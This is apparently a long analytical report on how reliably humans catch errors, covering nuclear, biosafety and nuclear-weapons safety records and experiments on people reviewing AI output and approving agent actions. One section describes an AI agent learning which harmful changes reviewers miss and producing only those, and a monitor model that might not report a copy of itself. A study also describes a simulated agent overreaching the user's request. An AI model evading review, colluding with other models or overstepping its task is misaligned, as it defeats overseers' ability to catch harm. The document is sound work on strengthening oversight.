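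Even after the organisers excluded the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the rest differed by a factor of about ten in one type of emergency and about a hundred in the other. No method was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic, which undermines the common practice of using a supposedly cautious method as a first screen. Many teams also underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. One team gave a failure probability of 2.5% to an action at which every crew failed. It had assumed that the operators would understand the situation once they opened the right emergency procedure.

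The crews' failures are more informative than the spread of the predictions. In one emergency, a pipe inside a steam generator ruptured, and all fourteen crews identified and isolated the right generator. When the organisers repeated it with the radiation readings disabled, seven of the fourteen failed to do so. In another emergency, the crews had to start emergency cooling when water levels fell below a threshold, but two of the three level gauges were faulty, so the written criterion could never be met. Seven of ten crews started cooling too late. Of the three that succeeded, two had mistakenly driven up the pressure, which triggered a separate instruction to start cooling. The success rate was therefore 30%, although only one of the ten crews worked out what was happening.

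All seven late crews started the cooling before the simulated core suffered damage. Most analysts had predicted worse, because they used THERP's rule that one error makes the next more likely. The student operators in Yang and Park's experiment, however, seemed to show strong dependence of that kind. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the Halden crews kept receiving new information as the plant changed. If so, a second reviewer at the bank will add more by seeing fresh evidence, such as the result of running the change, than by rereading the summary that misled the first reviewer.

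The simulator could not test claims of very high reliability, because when none of fourteen crews failed at an action, the data were compatible with a failure probability anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%. The first study also could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person using it, so NRC ran another at an American plant, with nine teams of analysts, four methods and four crews. This time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers, as they normally would. Their predictions were somewhat closer together, but teams using the same method still disagreed, and some teams reached similar numbers for different reasons.

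The workforce formula's result changes greatly if the estimate for each individual is wrong by a factor of ten. The formula gives a 39% yearly chance of a serious error among 5,000 people, but the true chance would be 5% if the individual estimate were ten times too high, and 99% if it were ten times too low.

### What biosafety incidents show about human error

With accident records, analysts don't have to guess the error rate, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are a useful case because they have layers of equipment, rules and trained staff, and because two American government programmes collect their incident reports. Most of these laboratories work at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment.

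Lynn Klotz, a biochemist who opposes nearly all research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous, analysed both collections in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019). Klotz reports that human error caused 67% of the incidents with potential exposure in one collection and 79.3% in the other. The counting rules are in Klotz's *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019).

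The higher figure comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. It received 749 incident reports from 2009 to 2015 and sorted them into seven categories. Klotz counted all 594 incidents in five categories, such as spills, needle sticks and animal bites, as human error. Klotz counted none from the other two, equipment failure and problems with protective gear. Klotz calls the result a BSL-3 figure, but the reports came from all the registered laboratories, about 70% of which were BSL-3.

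For the lower figure, Klotz obtained detailed reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) covering 2004 to 2017, classified 128 incidents one by one, and attributed 86 to human error. This method is better because it does not treat every spill as a person's fault, which may partly explain the lower percentage. The collection is narrower, however, because laboratories had to report to NIH only if the pathogen contained recombinant DNA, and many seem not to have reported at all.

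Klotz argues that missing reports hardly affect the percentage of incidents caused by human error, because they shrink the number of human errors and the total by the same factor. That holds only if staff report their own errors as readily as equipment failures. One graduate student in the NIH reports grazed her finger with a needle while treating mice infected with chikungunya virus, saw no blood, and reported it only after she developed a fever and a rash. If laboratories reported every equipment failure but only half of the human errors, the true share of human error would be about 80%, rather than the 67% in the NIH data.

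Both percentages measure the share of reported incidents that involved human error. They are not error rates, because nobody counted the procedures that staff carried out safely. If a laboratory fixed all its faulty equipment, it would become safer, but its human error percentage would rise to 100%.

The label "human error" also depends on where the investigator stops. In one NIH report, a staff member left a tap running, and waste water backed up through the floor drains of a high-containment suite. Klotz lists this as a human error. But the waste water treatment system could not handle the volume, and its high-water alarm never reached the right maintenance staff. In James Reason's terms, leaving the tap running was the active failure and the alarm problem was a latent condition. The incident helps show why *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, an ergonomics review, concludes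 that researchers should move from studying individual errors to studying the failure of whole systems.

Klotz's breakdown of errors by type is more useful to a safety manager than the headline figures. About 68% of the human errors in the NIH data were errors of skill, such as fumbles and spills, 25% involved rules, and only 3.4% came from a lack of knowledge. More training would do little to prevent the fumbles. Klotz suggests using blunt plastic needles to move liquids and carts to carry containers, which remove the opportunity for the error.

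Some failures never entered the records. The select agent programme's forms had no question about whether an incident involved incomplete inactivation, meaning that staff had failed to kill a pathogen before sending it to a less secure laboratory. The programme knew of ten such cases from 2003 to 2015, and government auditors found eleven more. In the best-known case, staff at a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing the samples were dead.

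### Why estimates of laboratory escape differ a millionfold

Several researchers have used such records to estimate how often a laboratory accident would start a pandemic, multiplying the frequency of accidental infections by the chance that one infection spreads. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* describes how widely the results differ. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby put the chance at 0.01% to 0.1% a year for one laboratory working on virulent, transmissible influenza. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who runs such a laboratory, replied that they had ignored important safety measures, and that an outbreak should happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is more than three million times that rate.

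The estimates appear to disagree partly because some cover one laboratory and others a whole group, and because some cover only an infection or release while others include a pandemic. Klotz estimated a 20% chance that at least one of ten laboratories would release such a virus within ten years, and a 15% chance that a release would seed a pandemic. Together, these figures imply a pandemic risk of about 0.03% per laboratory per year, well inside Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Using Klotz's NIH data would raise it five- to tenfold. In a risk assessment that the US government commissioned, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that American influenza and coronavirus laboratories would have an accidental infection once every three to 8.5 years, with a 1 in 250 chance of a pandemic each time. For the whole country, that implies one pandemic about every 750 to 2,100 years.

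Fouchier's estimate is therefore the outlier. It presumably assumes that each safety measure greatly reduces whatever risk the others leave, and it leaves almost no room for common-cause failures. If a single fault had a one-in-a-million chance each year of defeating every safeguard and starting an outbreak, an outbreak would be about 33,000 times more likely than Fouchier estimated. SARS viruses alone had escaped from laboratories at least five times in the two decades before Undark's article, though not all of those laboratories had his precautions.

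The remaining differences are harder to settle. Analysts have to choose which past accidents are relevant to a new laboratory, how much to credit its precautions and whether to include theft or sabotage. Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the Gryphon report, thinks that estimating the absolute risk is a bad idea because data on human error in laboratories are too sparse. He defends the report as a comparison of the risks of different experiments. Klotz thinks the incident reports are sufficient. Casagrande's view seems stronger, because switching from one collection of reports to the other changes Klotz's own answer by a factor of five to ten. But the sparse data also leave Lipsitch and Inglesby's range plausible, and even the bottom of that range is high for an event that could kill millions of people.

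### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

This dispute rests on an older one about whether good management can prevent accidents in a dangerous system indefinitely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems it cannot. He was writing after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

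Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little time to stop and think. Small failures happen in every system, but in one with both properties, a few will sooner or later combine in an unforeseen way and spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

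He thought two standard remedies would disappoint. Extra safeguards add parts that can interact in new ways. Better management faces conflicting requirements, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that had both properties but seemed to be avoiding disasters for long periods: American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, kept back-ups for both people and equipment, and looked hard for small errors. They also seemed to get around Perrow's management dilemma. A carrier is strictly hierarchical in routine work, but when the pace rises, decisions move to whoever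 knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. In one often-told case, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and his superiors commended him.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test the two theories against each other. It seemed a hard case for Perrow, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation, and few organisations had stronger reasons to be careful. But Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this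 alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Some of the dangers came from the safeguards. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

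Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the military learned less from near misses than the Berkeley group's account would predict, because investigators often had reasons to play them down. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how certain organisations achieve unusual reliability and had never promised that it would last.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence that the safeguards were reliable. By the 3/n rule, 48 years without one, from 1945 to 1993, are compatible with a rate as high as one every 16 years. Both theories can also accommodate almost any outcome. Defenders of high reliability theory can explain a disaster by saying that the organisation had let its standards slip, and Perrow's defenders can explain the absence of one by saying that it is only a matter of time. Sagan's near misses are more persuasive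 than either argument. They show how flawed the safeguards were, but something stopped each incident, even if it was sometimes one man in a car, so they do not establish that a catastrophe was bound to follow.

### Using this evidence for AI work

Perrow's two properties apply to AI systems with little adjustment. Software failures at the trading firm Knight Capital and the security company CrowdStrike, which a later section covers, spread quickly through tightly coupled systems. Organisations can partly choose how tightly coupled their systems are. A bank that lets an agent change its live payments software directly has a tightly coupled system. It can loosen the coupling by releasing the agent's changes to 1% of customers first, with a day's delay and a tested way to reverse them, so that people have time to notice a problem. A staged release like this may do more for safety than adding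 another reviewer, because it does not depend on anyone spotting the fault in advance.

An AI company can also adopt the carrier's rule that anyone may stop the work, at least formally, by giving every engineer the power to suspend an agent. Whether engineers use that power will depend on how the company treated the last person who suspended an agent over a false alarm. Incident reporting also transfers, as does the lesson of the anthrax shipments that organisations can count a type of failure only if their reporting forms cover it.

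The numerical error rates transfer much less well to AI oversight. HEART's multipliers give reasonable grounds for thinking that a reviewer's deadline is a bigger problem than her boredom, but her actual miss rate could easily be ten times higher or lower than the method predicts. Researchers could compare HEART with known error rates for established tasks, but organisations that deploy AI agents mostly have only a few years of incidents, recorded in different ways.

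AI reviewers' tasks also keep changing. Control room and flight deck crews practise largely the same operations on the same equipment for years. An AI company may replace the model that its reviewers oversee several times a year, and each new model may make different mistakes, so what reviewers learned about the old one can mislead them. The organisations that the Berkeley group studied became reliable through long repetition, and it is unclear how reliable they would be without it.

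The largest difference is that an AI agent, unlike a valve, can choose when to fail. Human reliability analysis treats a check's misses as chance events with an average rate, and that average can be meaningless if an agent is trying to get past the check. Suppose that reviewers miss 2% of most kinds of harmful change but 82% of one unusual kind, which makes up a tenth of the total. Their average miss rate is 10%. If an agent learns which kind gets through and produces only that kind, reviewers will miss 82% of its harmful changes. Training that rewards an agent whenever reviewers approve its work could teach it this habit even if it has no plan to deceive.

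Nuclear security is a closer precedent for AI oversight than nuclear safety, because guards must assume that an intruder, or one of their own colleagues, is looking for the weak point. Sagan argued in 2004 that hiring more guards can make a site less secure, partly because each new guard is another potential insider threat. A company that adds a second AI model to monitor the first takes a similar risk if the two share a developer or training data. It should test whether the monitor would report a copy of itself.

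## Experiments on people who check AI output

Engineers estimate a checker's miss rate from general tables, but experimenters can measure it by planting errors, called seeded errors, in AI output and counting how many the checker misses. In the usual design, participants judge a series of cases with advice from an AI system, or from something they believe to be one. The experimenter knows the right answer to every case and arranges for some of the advice to be wrong.

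Counting how often people agree with wrong advice overstates the advice's influence, because they would have made some of the same mistakes alone. Some experimenters compare the same people's accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Others give one group error-free advice and another group flawed advice, or record each participant's answer before and after the advice appears.

The results depend on three quantities. Let A be the share of cases that the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and u the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. When there are only two possible answers,

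accuracy of the pair = A × (1 − u) + (1 − A) × c

The person improves on the AI alone only if (1 − A) × c is larger than A × u. If the AI is 90% accurate and the person corrects 60% of its errors, they must wrongly override fewer than one in 15 of its right answers. If the AI is 99% accurate and the person still corrects 60% of its errors, the limit is about one in 165. The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a human check to raise overall accuracy. But an organisation may consider one kind of error worse than the other, and overall accuracy doesn't reflect that. The hypothetical bank would probably accept many needless refusals to prevent one leak of customer records, so it would care more about c than about u.

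### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether experts notice a failing AI. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. They told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but scripted its answers so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

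Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own judgement first, then saw the recommendation and could revise it. The second arrangement is a "cognitive forcing" technique, meant to make people think before a machine's answer can influence them.

The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right nine times out of ten. By the formula above, they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than physicians had done before seeing its advice. The accuracy of those unaided verdicts did not decline significantly over the session, so the recordings were probably not getting harder. In the last block, the AI's recommendations were all wrong, but 42%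 of the final answers still agreed with them.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the number rose to 18. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Physicians who gave their verdict first became less confident in their initial verdicts, even though these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system.

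Giving a verdict before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, the physicians who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The difference in how the two groups' scores changed over the four blocks was statistically significant. But with 24 physicians in each group and scores this scattered, a gap as large as the one in the last block would appear by chance about one time in eleven if the technique made no difference. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that the technique failed here, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

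Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to define successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or the person does no worse with the AI than they would have done unaided. While the AI was working well, the physicians in their study did not improve on its performance, and once it stopped working well, they did worse than they would have done unaided. The setting was artificial, since in practice physicians can examine the patient and read the notes. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The mismatched pictures may also explain part of the result in the last block.

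### How general automation bias is

Psychologists had found similar behaviour long before language models existed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments, many on aviation tasks, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Practice and instructions did not reliably fix the problem, which affected teams as well as individuals.

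In a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, radiologists were much less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions improved accuracy, so the wrong ones did less harm than the full gap suggests.

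Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, a person working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Pairs also tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This fits the formula, because a person who is better at the task can override the AI's errors without changing many of its right answers. The evidence on language models in healthcare is less settled. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on healthcare AI safety, a 2026 meta-analysis found possible benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty.

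In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) gave participants in the Netherlands the same advice, labelled either as an algorithm's prediction or as a human expert's. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In a second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whatever its source, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither special deference to algorithms nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

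Their findings are compatible with the medical ones, because the experiments make different comparisons. A radiologist who accepts a machine's wrong answer might accept a senior colleague's wrong answer as readily. Whether the radiologist would do so matters for a theory of why people err, but the error gets through either way. Selective adherence would matter more to an organisation, because it affects which errors get through. A benefits clerk who checks surprising decisions closely and accepts unsurprising ones could have an acceptable average miss rate and still pass nearly every wrongful accusation against a group she already distrusts.

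### Wrong advice from language models

Language models explain their answers fluently, which may make wrong answers more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this risk, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

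Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given clean recommendations averaged 85% and those given flawed ones averaged 73%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was correct 18 percentage points less often among physicians given flawed recommendations.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed recommendations did no damage in those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, hardly affects the result, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer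 errors of its own, but there is little reason to think that physicians would spot the remaining ones more easily.

### Reviewing code and approving an agent's actions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a safeguard in code that states what must be true at a given point in a program. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement.

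Suppose a team uses such programmers as a filter and one assertion in ten is wrong. The reviewers would accept 51% of the wrong assertions and 74% of the correct ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would then be wrong, compared with 10% before review, and the team would have discarded about a quarter of its correct assertions.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied where such checks fail. They gave 36 people who could program in Python six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic tests in another two. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. In one of the tasks with a silent defect, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but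 it ignored refunds. Participants could have found the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, a miss rate of 61%. The 71 attempts ended as follows:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
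| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, the participant did something beyond the required tests, so an activity log would have made nearly every review look diligent. Participants rated their confidence four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 defects they missed, so confidence was no better as a guide. Those who described themselves as advanced programmers caught 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

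The earlier examples in which reviewers missed 10% or 20% of harmful changes look optimistic compared with these results. But few participants considered themselves advanced programmers, and the miss rate depended heavily on the type of defect. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in another task. A single miss rate for "human review of AI code" would mean little without a description of the errors.

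Many people will supervise agents that do office chores rather than programming. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background oversee an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to read private messages and to announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these actions.

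Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Even so, participants allowed about a third of the other actions. One in five participants let the agent publish the user's travel plans.

### Remedies that experimenters have tested

**Forming a view first.** The heart-sound result goes against some earlier evidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews this research and reports that cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in experiments with one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing techniques all failed. They were least effective for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The technique thus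 seems to work for some tasks and people, but nobody can yet predict which.

Asking physicians for their own view first may still be worthwhile, because it creates a record of how often they and the AI disagree. If physicians alone are right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with a 90% accurate system in 30% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 45%. Hardly any physician could notice that change over ten cases. But if a malfunction caused that drop in accuracy, a hospital that pooled ten verdicts from each of 24 physicians could detect it, because disagreements would rise from about 72 to 108, far more than chance would explain. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to spot such shifts.

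**Explanations.** In some studies, showing people the AI's reasons made them more willing to accept wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Checking a highlighted route through a maze is easier than finding one, but checking a paragraph of plausible medical reasoning may not be easier than working out the answer. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points and explanations based on the image gave no significant protection. Kaufman and Murali also found no overall benefit from explaining the assertions in plain language.

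The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, with only a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

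Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses support this less than the overall scores do. Radiologists went along with a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a bare answer. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. When the researchers kept only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, though this excluded many of the cases where the format could matter most. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better advice, or from a greater willingness to accept good advice. The ranked list was clearly harmful in one respect, as radiologists followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. They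 seem to have taken the list of alternatives as a sign that the thinking had already been done.

**Warnings about specific cases.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to show physicians which AI recommendations might be wrong. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group also saw a score and a traffic light based on accuracy ratings of the recommendation by three language models from other families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

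This is among the more promising results, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The trial may also overstate the method's benefit, because other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to make themselves. Kohli found that AI judges also tend to be wrong on the same items, and the traffic light would presumably be green for those items. A physician who had learned to rely on the light might then check them less carefully than one who had never seen it.

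**Training and feedback.** Both groups in the trial of 44 physicians had taken the course on AI, so the trial did not measure the course's effect. It did show that 20 hours of instruction were not enough to prevent a large loss of accuracy. Feedback on a person's own misses may help more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects that they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants checked about as often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at targeting their checks and interpreting what they found. Practice and suspicion could each explain part of the gain. One participant said that seeing the results had made them think the questions might contain a trap.

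Any alertness people gain from a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference is real, occasional visible failures would do little to help a reviewer who sees hundreds of correct changes between defects.

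Organisations often respond to doubts about one reviewer by adding another, but none of the trials described here tested a second human reviewer. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams too. A useful test would hide the AI's recommendation and the first reviewer's verdict from the second reviewer until the second had decided, so that the two did not share a cause of error. The experiments on forming a view first leave it uncertain how much this would help once the two reviewers discussed their verdicts.

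**Lower workload.** Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that removing competing tasks should improve monitoring, but giving people fewer decisions did not help in Yan's experiment. For one group, a language model let through eight of the agent's 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Although 70% of their prompts were genuine warnings, these participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among those who judged all 18 actions.

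Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided case by case. Later recruits all went into the rules group, which weakens the comparison. The rules group may have blocked fewer actions because people feel protected by rules they have written themselves, but the experiment did not test this.

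In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This difference does not show that more time per case would help people catch more defects, because the longer average includes time spent on repairs.

### How the laboratory differs from the workplace

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most real work. The AI was wrong in half of the heart-sound recordings overall, and in the ChatGPT trial, half of the recommendations given to the flawed group contained errors. An experimenter who used realistic rates, such as the bank's one harmful change in 100, would need thousands of cases to observe a few misses. Experimenters usually raise the error rate instead, which probably makes people look better at catching errors than they are, because participants meet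 errors often enough to stay suspicious. Dratsch and colleagues tried to counter this by starting with ten correct suggestions, but that is a short record compared with months of correct answers.

Low stakes may make people check AI output less carefully in experiments than they would at work. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need much effort. A physician with a real patient would presumably try harder, and so might an engineer who will be named in the incident report.

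The sessions are also short. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, which is too little time for alert fatigue to develop or for skills to fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the abilities oversight requires, so people get worse at checking the longer they do it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice in the underlying work. Even a one-hour experiment cannot confirm this decline or test whether such measures prevent it.

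Experimenters also decide what counts as an error, which is harder to do in real work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. The users' ideas of a correct result were subjective and changed over time. A reviewer at the bank may have to work out what the engineer wanted before she can tell whether the agent did it.

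Finally, participants work outside an organisation. Nobody complains when they reject a recommendation, no queue builds up behind them, and no manager counts their approvals. They also have no experienced colleague to ask and no later test to catch what they miss. These differences could raise or lower the miss rate, so a comparison between two groups in the same experiment is more trustworthy than either group's miss rate. The bank can use these trials to choose which remedies to try first, but it would have to plant errors in its own review queue to learn how many its reviewers miss.

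## What records and surveys show about everyday review

An organisation that has never planted errors in its review queue still has a log, which usually shows how many items reviewers approved, how often they overrode the AI system, how long each item stayed open and how many alerts they dismissed. Unlike the experiments, these numbers come from real work with real stakes, but none of them measures the share of errors that reviewers missed.

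### Why an approval rate is ambiguous

Let b be the share of items that are harmful, m the reviewers' miss rate and f the share of harmless items that they wrongly reject. Then

approval rate = 1 − b × (1 − m) − (1 − b) × f

Very different values of b and m can produce the same approval rate. Suppose two teams at the hypothetical bank each review 1,000 changes:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
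| Harmful changes | 30 | 150 |
| Harmful changes rejected | 27 | 27 |
| Harmless changes rejected | 3 | 3 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 82% |
| Harmful changes approved | 3 | 123 |

Team A has a good agent and careful reviewers, while Team B has a poor agent and inattentive ones. A manager who sees only the approvals and rejections cannot tell the two teams apart. Asking a senior engineer to check the rejections would not help, because she would find that 27 out of 30 of each team's rejections were justified.

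She would learn much more from the approvals. In a random sample of 100 approved changes, she would probably find no harmful ones from Team A and about 13 from Team B. This check works only if she is more reliable than the first reviewers and doesn't share their blind spots. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI output, makes the broader point that if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one verdict per item is generally not enough to work out how accurate the AI is. The organisation needs repeated verdicts on the same items, an expert to settle them, or seeded errors.

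### Radiologists who overrule the AI

Commentators sometimes cite a hospital study of 32,501 scans as evidence that human oversight works. Radiologists at Northwell, an American hospital network, used a detection tool from the company Aidoc to look for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). They disagreed with the tool in about 2% of cases. Specialist chest radiologists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them, according to the trade outlet DOTmed. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* uses this result to argue that companies should invest in experienced reviewers as well as better models.

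The study is good evidence that the overrides were useful. The radiologists found clots that the tool had missed, which made up 15% of all confirmed clots. They were also usually right to dismiss the tool's warnings, since the specialists agreed with them in 85.6% of the cases where only the tool flagged a clot.

However, the specialists reviewed only the scans on which the radiologists and the tool disagreed. There were about 650 of these, and the radiologists were wrong on roughly 75. If the radiologists and the tool were both wrong on 1% of the remaining scans, that would add about 320 errors that nobody looked for. When automation bias leads a radiologist to accept a wrong answer from the tool, the case counts as an agreement, so this design cannot detect it.

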